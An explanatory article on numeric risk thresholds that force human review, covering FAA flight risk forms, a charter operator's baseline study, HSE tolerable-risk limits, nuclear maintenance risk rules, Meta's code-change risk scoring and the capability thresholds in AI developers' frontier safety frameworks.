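# Numeric risk thresholds that force human review before a flight, an operation or an AI release

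## What is a numeric review threshold, and how does one work before a flight?

A numeric review threshold is a preset value of some measure of risk, above which a named person must review a case before it goes ahead. For example, a charter pilot adds up points for darkness, rain and an inexperienced colleague, and if the total exceeds the company's threshold, the chief pilot must review the flight before it departs. Hospitals, banks and nuclear plants have similar procedures. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have had them too, in published safety policies that set the levels of ability at which a model needs added safeguards, or a decision by senior staff, before release. All these organizations set their thresholds in advance so that a person in a hurry doesn't decide whether a case needs review.

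Thresholds are easiest to see in aviation, because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has published a full form with a worked example. Both are in *Flight Risk Assessment Tool* (2007), a notice to operators numbered InFO 07015. A flight risk assessment is a form or app that a pilot or operator completes before a flight, and it produces a risk score by adding points for the hazards present. A working group on turbine-powered aircraft drew up the FAA's form after reviewing accident data.

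### The 2007 form and its example

The form lists 38 hazards. Eight concern the pilots, such as a captain with fewer than 200 hours in the aircraft type or a crew with less than ten hours' rest before duty. Another 27 concern the operating environment, from a wet runway to a trip announced less than four hours ahead, and the last three concern equipment. Each hazard has a fixed value between 2 and 5. If the hazard is present, its value goes into the right-hand column; if it is absent, the column stays empty. The risk score is the sum of that column:

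S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₈x₃₈

Here w is the value printed beside a hazard, and x is 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if it is not. The 38 values add up to 146, but no flight could reach that total because some hazards, such as twilight and night, exclude each other.

In the FAA's example, a crew plans to fly from Dallas to an airport near Atlanta. Five lines of the form apply. The captain has fewer than 200 hours in the type (5 points), and the first officer has flown less than 100 hours in the last 90 days (3). The runway is wet (3), the flight is at night (5), and the crosswind at the destination exceeds 15 knots (4).

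5 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 20

The chief pilot, who manages the company's pilots, now reviews the flight. He keeps the captain but replaces the first officer with one who has flown more than 100 hours in the last 90 days, which removes 3 points. He also changes the destination to an airport where he expects no crosswind, which removes 4. The total is now 5 + 3 + 5 = 13. The FAA describes this as work on three hazards, although the captain's 5 points stay in the total.

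A more important oddity in the example is that it gives two different thresholds for review. The FAA first describes a company that sends any score over 20 to the chief pilot and forbids any flight that scores above 25. A few lines later, it says the company's chief pilot must approve any score over 15. The flight scores exactly 20, so under the lower threshold the chief pilot reviews it and changes both the crew and the airport. Under the higher one, the original crew would fly the original plan without review, although a threshold of "20 or more" would have caught the flight. The inconsistency is probably an editing slip, but it shows how much can depend on a number that the hazards don't determine.

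### The parts of a threshold

Two other FAA schemes show the parts of a threshold more clearly. The first is a binding rule for US helicopter air ambulances, section 135.617 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *Operations control centers* (2025) gives its current text. The second is a free tool, offered mainly to private pilots, that sorts risk scores into green, yellow and red. The FAA's page *Flight Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* explains it.

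| Part | FAA's 2007 example | FAA air ambulance rule | FAA's current tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sum of points for 38 hazards | The operator's own risk analysis, covering at least terrain, landing site, fuel, crew and weather | Total score in three colour bands |
| Cut-off | Over 20 or over 15; no flight above 25 | A level that the operator sets beforehand | The edges of yellow and red |
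| Who scores | Pilot or operator | The pilot in command, who signs the worksheet | The pilot |
| When | While planning the flight | Before the first leg | While planning the flight |
| Who reviews | The chief pilot | The operator's management | A contact such as a flight instructor |
| What the reviewer may decide | Accept, reject or mitigate | Approve the release on record, or withhold approval | Nothing; the contact suggests ways to lower the risk |
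| If nobody answers | Not stated | No approval, so no release | The pilot decides alone |

The bottom row is easy to forget when a company writes its procedure, but it determines whether the crew needs approval or only advice. An air ambulance flight above the threshold stays on the ground by default. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Helicopter Air Ambulance Operations* (2015), states that a value above the preset level "will require management approval or preclude operations". The FAA's 2007 example doesn't specify a default, so a crew that cannot reach the chief pilot at eleven at night has to guess whether to wait or go. Users of the current tool don't have this problem, because the contact only offers an opinion.

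Scoring is also difficult because the person who fills in the form is usually the person who wants to fly. The FAA's leaflet for pilots, *Flight Risk Assessment Tools*, gives two reasons for scoring the risk on paper anyway. People who weigh hazards in their heads consider them one at a time and miss the cumulative effect, and they bias the assessment towards what they hope to do. Writing things down lets a pilot set limits away from the pressure of a particular trip. It does less to make the entries honest, because the pilot still fills them in with the trip in mind.

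Larger air ambulance operators have a further safeguard against worksheets that understate the risk. A company with ten or more air ambulance helicopters must run an operations control center. Under section 135.619, a trained specialist there must verify every entry on the worksheet, help the pilot reduce the risks, and state in writing that, in their professional judgment, the flight can go safely. The specialist does this for every flight, whatever its score, so at least one other person checks a worksheet even when its score is too low. A review required only above the cut-off would not guarantee that check.

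A score describes the flight as the pilot expects it when scoring it, so it can become outdated if conditions change. In its 2015 guidance, the FAA says the operator should reconsider the authorization if a major risk factor changes materially, especially if the weather deteriorates. The FAA does not ask for a completely new assessment whenever the destination changes, if the first one accounted for such contingencies.

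A review also requires a second person. The 2007 notice mentions operations in which the pilot is also the chief pilot and the owner, but advises them only to find a strategy for elevated risk that suits them. NBAA (2026), the trade association of US business aviation, reports that 54 percent of operators under Part 135, the rules for US charter and air taxi flights, have two aircraft or fewer. At the smallest of these firms, the reviewer may be the person who filled in the form. The agency suggests that private pilots use an outside contact, such as an instructor. This would provide a second person, but one with no power to stop the flight.

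### Review thresholds and hard limits

Unlike the 15 and the 20, the 25 in the FAA's example is a hard limit. The company forbids any flight that scores above it, whatever a reviewer thinks. The chief pilot may accept a score of 22 as it stands. If the score is 26, he can approve the trip only after changing the plan (another crew, another airport, a departure after sunrise) to bring the score down to 25 or below.

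The 2015 air ambulance guidance uses colours for both devices. A flight in the green zone may go. In yellow, someone responsible for operational control should decide before departure, and in red nobody should authorize the flight until further controls have removed or reduced the hazard. The current tool for private pilots uses the same three colours less strictly. Its heading for red reads "No-Go", but the advice beneath is to consider cancelling unless the pilot can safely manage the risks, so red is a review threshold with the pilot as the reviewer. Anyone comparing safety policies has to read the instructions under each label to tell whether it calls for a review or a stop.

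### What a risk score leaves out

A risk score ranks flights but doesn't give a probability, so a score of 20 doesn't mean a flight is twice as dangerous as one that scores 10. A risk threshold in the strict sense, such as one death per million people a year, is a frequency that someone could in principle check against accident records. Risk scores can be compared only with other scores from the same form, and in practice from the same company, because the FAA lets operators add hazards and change values and expects each operator's version to become unique over time. A flight that scores 18 at one charter firm may be safer than one that scores 15 at another.

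The values rest on judgment. According to the notice, the form already accounts for how probable an event is, how severe it would be and how it weighs against other aspects of the operation, but the FAA shows no calculation for any of the 38 figures. The 2015 guidance includes a sample scale that rates severity from 1 (little consequence) to 5 (multiple deaths, equipment destroyed) and, separately, likelihood from 1 (almost inconceivable) to 5 (likely to occur many times). These ratings are still ranks, and arithmetic on them cannot yield an expected number of deaths, because an event rated 5 for likelihood is far more than five times as frequent as one rated 1.

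Fixed point values also make the score change in steps rather than gradually. A captain with 199 hours in the aircraft type adds 5 points, while one with 200 hours adds none. Crosswinds of 16 and 29 knots both add 4 points.

A deeper limitation of addition is that each hazard contributes the same number of points whatever other hazards are present. Suppose a flight has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and that night triples the chance, as does a captain who is new to the aircraft type. A night flight with that captain has a nine-in-a-million chance if the two hazards multiply, but five in a million if each adds its own excess of two in a million. The flight scores 5 + 5 = 10 on the form either way. Points could represent multiplied risks if each value were proportional to the logarithm of a measured risk ratio, since adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, but nothing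 in the 2007 notice suggests that the working group did this. Some pairs of hazards are also worse than multiplication implies. Darkness plausibly matters more at an airport with no weather reporting, where the crew can neither look up the conditions nor see them coming. A sum leaves out this extra risk unless the form has a separate line for the pair.

A single grave hazard can also get lost in the total. Severe turbulence is worth 5 points on the form, the same as an empty repositioning flight. A flight into severe turbulence (5) and moderate to severe icing (5), with thunderstorms at the destination (4), scores 14 if nothing else applies, which is below both review cut-offs in the FAA's example. Most pilots would find that flight much more alarming than the one to Atlanta, which scored 20.

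One remedy is to let a single risk trigger review. Under the 2015 guidance, air ambulance operators obtain approval when "a single or cumulative risk" exceeds the preset level, so severe icing alone can send a flight to a manager even if the total is low. The 2007 form has no such provision, but a company that adopts the form could add one to its procedures.

### False alarms and misses

The flight through ice and thunderstorms is a miss, meaning a dangerous case that doesn't trigger a review. The opposite error, a false alarm, is a review forced on a safe case. Suppose an experienced crew flies an empty aircraft back to its base, a small airfield without a control tower, on a clear winter night. Night operation, repositioning flight and uncontrolled airport add 5 points each, and winter operation adds 3. The total is 18, so under the "over 15" policy the crew must consult the chief pilot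 about a landing it may make every week. A careful reader of the form might also tick the line for a control tower that is not operating, which adds 3 points and brings the total to 21. Both readings of the form are defensible, but their totals fall on opposite sides of the other cut-off.

Lowering the cut-off misses fewer dangerous flights but flags more harmless ones. A company that goes from "over 20" to "over 15", for example, also sends the chief pilot every flight that scores between 16 and 20. Because accidents are rare, most flagged flights will be harmless almost wherever the cut-off is set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of an operator's next 10,000 flights would end badly if nobody stepped in, and that the cut-off flags 8 of those 10 along with 5 percent of the rest. The chief pilot then reviews about 508 flights, and about 500 of them would have landed safely anyway,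 even though this is a rather good threshold. The other two dangerous flights go unnoticed until something happens.

The FAA tells operators to set realistic thresholds and warns that if every flight falls within the acceptable range under any condition, so that none is ever reviewed, the thresholds are probably wrong. Its notice has no matching test for thresholds that trigger too many reviews, and gives no target for the share of flights that a chief pilot should expect to review.

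### What US rules make compulsory

Operators don't have to use the 2007 form. An InFO is an advisory notice, and this one recommends that operators study the tool and decide whether to adopt it as published or modify it. Operators also choose their own cut-offs, as the ones in the example are for an imaginary company.

Helicopter air ambulance operators, by contrast, have needed an FAA-approved preflight risk analysis since a rule change in 2014. The analysis must cover terrain, weather and the crew's condition, and include a way to find out whether another operator has already turned down the same request. It must also include procedures for getting and documenting management's approval to release a flight "when a risk exceeds a level predetermined by the certificate holder", meaning the operator. The pilot in command signs the worksheet with the date and time, and the operator keeps it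 for at least 90 days.

Review is compulsory above the threshold, but each operator sets its own threshold. Two companies that serve the same hospital may lawfully choose different ones, and the main restraint on a company that prefers a very high threshold is that the FAA must approve its analysis. The regulation does not require the threshold to be a number. The numerical approach comes from the FAA's 2015 guidance, which describes a total risk value and calls for written policies that define acceptable risk in numerical terms. Although the guidance often uses the word "must", it is explicitly not mandatory.

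Medical flights have a binding rule because they are urgent. The FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* describes calls at two in the morning to unfamiliar landing sites, with crews trying to get a patient to hospital within an hour of an injury. The guidance is meant to keep that urgency out of the risk score. It reports as best practice that the patient's condition should play no part in the risk analysis and that nobody should tell the pilot about it before the decision. It also discourages managers from calling a flight a "mission", a word it traces to military flying and the idea of acceptable losses.

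In its *Conformity Review of Helicopter Air Ambulance Risk Analysis Programs* (2022), the FAA gave its inspectors 120 days to check whether every air ambulance operator's risk analysis complied with section 135.617. The FAA acted on a recommendation that accident investigators made after a fatal crash in Ohio in 2019.

For the rest of commercial flying, the relevant rules are in Part 5 of the same Title 14. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended Part 5 from the airlines to charter, commuter and air tour operators and some manufacturers. A safety management system is an organization-wide procedure for finding hazards and controlling their risks. Part 5 defines risk as "the composite of predicted severity and likelihood of the potential effect of a hazard". Each company must define a process for determining what risk is acceptable, judge whether a proposed control would make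 a risk acceptable before applying it, and identify which levels of management have authority to accept risk.

These are the parts of a threshold: a measure, a cut-off and a reviewer. But the FAA calls the rule performance-based, meaning that operators choose their own methods. Part 5 prescribes neither a score for each flight nor a cut-off, so a company could comply without using a form like the one from 2007. The duty to name who may accept risk does not apply where a single pilot performs every function of the business. When commenters asked for proof that such systems reduce accidents, the FAA acknowledged a lack of studies showing that they do. It pointed instead to accidents that a safety management system might have prevented, including ten from 2020 and 2021 that killed 27 people.

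Existing charter and air tour operators have until May 28, 2027 to put a system in place and declare their compliance. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reports that more than a quarter of respondents to a helicopter sector survey were unprepared or only in the early stages. According to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026), most operators had not yet said they would meet the requirement as of August 2026.

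## How are the cut-off numbers chosen?

The FAA leaves the cut-off to each operator, so every company that adopts a risk score has to pick a number. It can base that number on the scores its flights usually get, the amount of risk that society tolerates, the cost of a review compared with the cost of an accident, or the number of cases its reviewers have time for. The approaches that look most rigorous need information that few organizations have.

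### The operator's own baseline

Chamberlain's *Building a Viable Flight Risk Assessment Process in Business Jet Operations* describes how a charter company in the American mountain west chose its thresholds. In 2008 the company had twelve aircraft and a three-page risk form that one of its pilots had brought from the US Air Force. Managers could show the form to an auditor, but the pilots did not know what the totals meant. The managers replaced it with the FAA's 2007 form, partly because they wanted hazards so easy to identify that ten pilots would give the same flight the same score.

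To find out what a normal score was, the company had its crews complete a form for every flight from mid-May to the end of September 2008, and again from mid-December to the end of March 2009. The crews handed in 734 assessments, 433 in summer and 301 in winter. The average score was 13.06 (11.64 in summer and 15.16 in winter). The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, was 7.47.

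The managers then had to decide how far above the average a flight should score before they stepped in. One of them had noticed that in many accident reports, one more problem seemed to turn a flight into an accident. He proposed adding 5 points, the value of one serious hazard, to the average, which would have put the threshold at about 18. The team eventually agreed to add a rounded standard deviation instead, and required management to help decide whether to fly if the score was above 22.

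The average plus one standard deviation is 13.06 + 7.47 = 20.53, which rounds to 21, not 22. Rounding each number up first, to 14 and 8, would give 22, but Chamberlain doesn't say that the team did this. Scores are whole numbers, so the choice between "over 21" and "over 22" affects only flights that score exactly 22. In the chart on the back of the company's forms, flights below 22 are "good to go" and flights above 22 need management, so a score of 22 falls in neither group.

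Chamberlain gives the mode, the most common score, as 24, which is a stranger figure because a score that high requires a review. Chamberlain says the scores didn't form a bell curve and that quite a few were unusually high. On a bell curve centered on 13, about one flight in ten would score above 22, but the most common score would be about 13. A second cluster of scores, perhaps from international flights, could explain the mode of 24, as could a typing error.

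The study doesn't report how many of the 734 flights scored above 22, although managers could have used that number to predict how many reviews to expect. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, puts the maximum at 36 percent of the flights, or about 265. The average and standard deviation alone can't rule out that many, which would mean a lot of phone calls for a company with twelve aircraft.

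The company also set a higher mitigation point of 36, above which the crew had to change something about the trip, such as the airport or the number of pilots. International flights scored much higher than others, and the managers worried that a low mitigation point would lose them business or encourage pilots to ignore the procedure. They therefore set it high enough to accommodate international flights, reasoning that management would already be reviewing any flight that scored above 22. The number is about three standard deviations above the average score, but the managers chose it to fit the flights the company already wanted to make, so it gives little indication of when a flight becomes too dangerous.

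Pilots' reluctance to report certain hazards also affected the baseline. They never ticked the line for less than ten hours' rest before duty, or the one for a landing that needs more than 80 percent of the runway. Both are legal on private flights but could be violations on charter flights, and pilots wouldn't admit to them even when they were legal. As a result, flights with tired crews looked more normal on paper than they were. The managers replaced the line about rest with one about flying during the body clock's night-time low, and lowered the runway figure to 60 percent, the planning limit for charter flights. Pilots could tick the new lines without admitting to a violation.

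A baseline also includes any hazard that a company meets every day. If a line on the form adds 5 points to every flight, the average rises by 5 and the standard deviation stays the same. The threshold therefore also rises by 5, and the company reviews the same flights as it would without that line. Chamberlain's company flew into the mountains on almost every other flight. Its managers asked one of the form's original developers whether they had to use the printed value for mountains, and decided to keep it and accept higher scores. The company's baseline therefore included some of the danger of mountain flying.

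After the two trial periods, Chamberlain's company stopped requiring a form for every flight. It required one only in certain circumstances, including trips at less than four hours' notice, flights between 22:00 and 05:00, training flights, and any flight with three hazards. On its final list, a form is appropriate but not compulsory for international flights. The company's standards officer had warned that pilots would treat the form as one more piece of paperwork, and a safety officer at another operator had seen this happen. Her company required an assessment for every flight, and crews openly filled in the forms at the end of the trip so that they had something to hand in.

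This policy saves paperwork, but a flight that meets none of the conditions never gets a score and so can't exceed the threshold. It also distorts the baseline, because the flights that still require a form are riskier than average. To correct for this, the company also required forms for some flights chosen at random. Schedulers rolled two dice for each booking and added a yellow form to the trip packet if they got a 7 or an 11, which happens 22 percent of the time. On busy days they forgot, so they later switched to shuffling the packets at the end of the day and choosing every fifth one. The averages moved by only a few decimals.

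Chamberlain claims only that the study was better than guessing, not that it was rigorous science, and that seems fair. A company can find its baseline in under a year, even if it has no accidents, and the managers who must enforce the threshold can explain where it came from. The baseline shows which flights are unusual for that company, but not whether its usual flights are safe enough.

### Tolerable risk

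An organization needs a limit on the harm itself to judge whether usual practice is safe enough. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out such limits in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. These risk thresholds limit a person's probability of death in a year.

| Annual risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups |
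| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for the wider good | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The upper limits work much like hard limits, although HSE can allow an activity to continue above them for exceptional reasons. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

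These figures also come from risks that people already tolerated, although they look more objective than a single charter company's average. In 1986, a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that public, expert and parliamentary opinion could respond to them. According to Risktec, a consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The criterion for 50 deaths comes from the risk posed by a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged to be just tolerable after improvements.

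A limit based on the most dangerous jobs rarely constrains other work, and HSE itself says that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit for workers. An employer in either industry could have let its risk increase several times without reaching the limit. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, notes that industry uses the HSE document widely and, as its title indicates, is critical of the results. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

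Before anyone can use an annual limit to trigger a review, they also have to convert it into a limit for a single decision. Suppose a pilot makes 400 equally risky flights a year. Under the annual limit of 1 in 1,000, each flight could carry a 1 in 400,000 risk of death. But if 20 of the flights are ten times as risky as the other 380, those 20 could each carry a risk of 1 in 58,000 under the same annual limit. Someone therefore has to decide how to divide the annual risk among the flights before setting a threshold for each one.

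Federal rules require US nuclear plants to assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. Plants may use numerical thresholds from an industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01, to do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the guideline, with clarifications, in *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018).

The calculation starts with the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. Engineers calculate it once with all equipment available and again with the equipment out of service. They multiply the difference by the length of the job:

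added probability = (frequency during the job − normal frequency) × duration in years

Suppose that taking a pump out of service raises the frequency of core damage by 3 in 100,000 a year and the repair takes 14 days. The added probability is 0.00003 × 14/365, or about 1.2 in a million. The guideline's lower threshold is one in a million, and this repair would reach it after about 12 days. Below one in a million, the plant uses its normal work controls. Between one in a million and one in 100,000, it should consider factors that the calculation leaves out and take steps to manage the risk. Above one in 100,000, it should not normally start the job voluntarily.

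Crossing the lower threshold doesn't necessarily lead to a review by a named person. Approval from plant management is only one of the responses the guideline suggests. Others include briefing the maintenance crew, working around the clock to finish sooner, and arranging backup equipment. For the threshold to force a review, a plant would have to make management's approval compulsory in its own procedures.

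Multiplying by duration creates two loopholes, the first of which is for very short jobs. A state that raises the core damage frequency by 2 in 1,000 a year adds only 0.9 in a million to the probability of core damage if it lasts four hours, so it stays below the threshold even though the plant is in a dangerous condition during those hours. Under a separate provision of the guideline, plants should think carefully before entering any state with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 a year, and should do so only very briefly.

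The other loophole is to split the work into two separate 7-day repairs, which each stay below the trigger but together add as much risk as the 14-day repair that crosses it. Under the guideline, plants should also manage aggregate risk, and those that routinely cross the thresholds should consider reviewing their past jobs. But a plant that kept splitting its jobs would not routinely cross the thresholds, so it might never have a reason to do that review.

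### The cost of a review

HSE's limits say little about when an extra check is worth the trouble, because most activities fall well below them. For that question, an organization can compare costs. Let p be the probability that a case ends in a loss if nobody reviews it, L the size of the loss, C the cost of a review, and e the share of the risk that a review removes. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organization pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. The review pays for itself when

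C + (1 − e)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves C < epL, so the threshold is

p > C/(eL)

For example, suppose a review costs 500 dollars, an accident would cost 20 million dollars, and a review removes 30 percent of the risk. The threshold is 500 / (0.3 × 20,000,000), or 1 in 12,000. The operator should review any flight with a higher probability of an accident and let the others depart without review.

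All three inputs to the formula are open to argument. The 500 dollars might cover an hour of the chief pilot's time and a short delay. If reviews also lead the company to cancel flights that would have been safe, the average cost could easily be 5,000 dollars, and the threshold would become 1 in 1,200. The loss, L, depends on whose losses the company counts. An owner who counts only an uninsured share of the aircraft will get a much smaller L than one who includes the passengers' lives, and so will review fewer flights.

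The value of e is the hardest to justify. If reviewers remove only 3 percent of the risk, the threshold rises tenfold to 1 in 1,200, and if they remove none of it, no flight is risky enough to make a review worthwhile. A company that chooses a threshold this way has to assume its reviews work before it has any evidence that they do.

HSE calls such comparisons "utility-based" and raises two objections. The comparisons leave out ethical considerations, since some people consider certain hazards unacceptable whatever the balance of costs, and they set no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear. HSE therefore keeps fixed limits for the highest risks and relies mainly on comparing costs and benefits below them. It also allows the comparison to favour safety, so an organization must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If an operator were willing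 to spend ten times the expected saving, a factor invented here for illustration, the threshold in the example would fall to 1 in 120,000.

A flight operator could combine the two in the same way, with a hard limit based on tolerable risk and a lower review threshold based on cost. But both thresholds are probabilities, and the FAA's form produces only points. To find the score that corresponds to 1 in 12,000, the operator would need to know how often flights with each score have accidents. Suppose it makes 100 flights a year that score above 20. If each has a 1 in 12,000 chance of an accident, the operator can expect one accident in 120 years.

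### Reviewers' capacity

Some organizations decide how many cases to review and then choose the riskiest ones. If reviewers have time for 5 cases out of every 100, the cut-off is the score that only 5 percent of past cases exceeded. The organization doesn't need to know the probability of an accident, as long as its scores rank the cases roughly by risk.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses to estimate how likely a software change is to cause a serious incident, meaning a fault that affects users. Meta had previously frozen parts of its code at sensitive times, such as the shopping period around Black Friday. At one stage, experts listed the risky parts of the code and the company held back every change to them, even one that only edited a comment. With the score, Meta could instead choose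 what share of changes to hold back.

The share of changes that Meta holds depends on its capacity to review them, how many engineers are available to repair faults, and how much harm a fault could do. On an ordinary day, Meta holds nothing. It holds the riskiest 5 percent of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are working, 10 percent when the possible effect on users is moderate, and 50 percent at the busiest times. An engineer whose change is held can revise it to lower the score, wait until the restrictions end, or give managers a standard reason for going ahead, which they may accept.

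Abreu and colleagues tested several scoring models on 181,052 code changes from July to early October 2023, which led to 305 serious incidents. The existing model was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that used about a dozen facts, such as the number of files changed and the programmer's experience. The best alternative was a language model with 13 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on Meta's past code changes and the incidents they caused. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

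| Share of changes held | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, language model | Changes held per incident caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding changes at random would catch 5, 10 and 50 percent of the incidents, so both models are much better than chance. The language model also did better than regression in a second part of Meta, where it had not been trained, catching 21.9, 39.4 and 88.8 percent of 160 incidents at the same cut-offs. That organization's own regression model caught 11.9, 26.3 and 84.4 percent.

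But even the better model, when it held only 5 percent of changes, missed almost three-quarters of the incidents, and more than 99 percent of the changes it held were false alarms. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment*, a set of slides about the work, Abreu (2024) explains that the team accepted the false alarms to try to catch as many incidents as possible, because incidents are so rare.

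Lowering the cut-off also brings diminishing returns. Among the 5 percent of changes that the language model rates riskiest, there is one incident for every 113 changes. The rate falls to one in 184 for the next 5 percent and one in 514 for the next 40 percent. A company that knew its costs could use these figures in the cost formula to decide how much review capacity is worth having. If a review removes 30 percent of the risk, reviewing the riskiest 5 percent saves money when an incident costs more than about 380 times as much as a review. Extending reviews from the riskiest 10 percent to the riskiest 50 percent saves money only when an incident costs more than about 1,700 times as much as a review.

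In this study, "caught" means only that a model would have held the change. Abreu and colleagues counted such cases among changes that had already gone into use. They did not test whether a reviewer would have found the fault, so the percentages are upper limits on what a review could prevent. They also acknowledge that their data come from one company and that they did not measure whether the score reduces the number or severity of incidents.

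Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact", but it gives no count of incidents. In the 2023 data, the half of changes that the language model rated less risky caused about 4 serious incidents per 10,000, so the claim is plausible if Meta released changes of similar risk. The 2024 result is evidence that low-scoring changes are fairly safe to release without a freeze, but it doesn't show that reviewing high-scoring ones helps.

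*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 15,000 code changes from the riskiest 5 percent to the usual process or a new one. In the new process, the software named an additional reviewer and displayed a warning if the author tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, but few did. The share of changes whose final version scored below the threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. This is good evidence that a numeric trigger can change how people work without adding much reviewing time. It is weaker evidence that the trigger reduces incidents, since a revised change can have a lower score without being safer.

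*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tests a similar idea on past data from Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The model found 78.8 percent of the risky changes, and 92.6 percent of the changes it flagged were risky. Prime Video freezes all changes during live events and had not yet tried the model during one. The 92.6 percent figure is far better than Meta's, but it depends heavily on how common risky changes are in the data. If half of the changes in the test were risky, for instance, only about 2 percent of the changes the same model flagged would be risky at Meta's incident rate. Anyone who sets a threshold from test results has to check that the share of dangerous cases in the test is about the same as in real life.

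Reviewing a fixed share of cases ignores the overall level of danger. If a charter company reviews the riskiest 5 percent of its flights each day, it will review some harmless ones in fine weather and miss dangerous ones when a storm covers the whole region. A cut-off fixed in advance from past scores avoids this, but the number of reviews jumps on stormy days, when the chief pilot is busiest.

### When accidents are rare

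All four approaches become harder to check as accidents become less frequent, but for different reasons.

| Starting point | What the organization must know | What goes wrong when accidents are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Its own baseline | The scores of its ordinary cases | Nothing reveals a threshold that is too high |
| Tolerable risk | The probability of harm in each case | Nobody can check the probability against experience |
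| Cost of a review | That probability, the two costs, and the share of risk that review removes | The benefit of review remains a guess |
| Reviewers' capacity | How many cases staff can review, and which are riskiest | There are too few accidents to learn the ranking from |

The baseline approach needs the least information, but it also makes a badly chosen threshold hardest to notice. Chamberlain's company could have set its threshold at 32 instead of 22 and still seen years of safe landings. Meta can learn from its mistakes much faster. It trained its models on 1,981 changes that had caused serious incidents, more than a charter operator could ever collect.

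Probabilities as small as those used for nuclear plants can't be measured directly. If each case has a probability p of an accident, the chance of no accidents in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. It would therefore take about three million uneventful repairs to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of each is below one in a million. Nuclear engineers get around this by modelling how failures of individual components could combine to damage the core. Component failures are common enough to count, but the estimate is still wrong if the model omits an important combination. AI developers have even less evidence to use when they set cut-offs for harms that have never occurred.

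Measuring the benefit of review also takes many cases. Suppose reviews remove 30 percent of the risk from flights with a 1-in-12,000 chance of an accident. A randomized trial would need about 1.8 million flights with review and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Among Meta's riskiest 5 percent of changes, at the incident rate in the 2023 data, the same test would need about 17,000 changes in each group. That is roughly twice the size of the trial Paraspatki and colleagues have already run.

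## What numbers do AI companies' safety frameworks use?

AI developers have no accident record they can use to set a cut-off for biological attacks or runaway research, so they set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs added safeguards or a review. Each company lists its thresholds in a frontier AI safety framework, along with the related tests, safeguards and decisions. Most of the thresholds are described in words, without numbers. The frameworks do use numbers for test scores, rules about when to test again, the failure rates companies allow for safeguards, and measures of how far AI speeds up AI research.

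### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Counterfactual means beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021, and that date is the only number in the threshold. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

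Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release. An internal group reviews whether they are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. At Critical, the model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what they must achieve. This is nearly a hard limit, but the company can lift it by writing that specification.

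Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It sets a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, but the level's definition includes no figure for either. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

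Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Two officials then rate the model's risk before any safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower.

One advantage of a description over a score is that it still applies when models outgrow a particular test. But experts would probably disagree about what counts as "meaningful" or "substantial", whereas Chamberlain's charter company wanted hazards defined so plainly that ten pilots would score a flight the same way.

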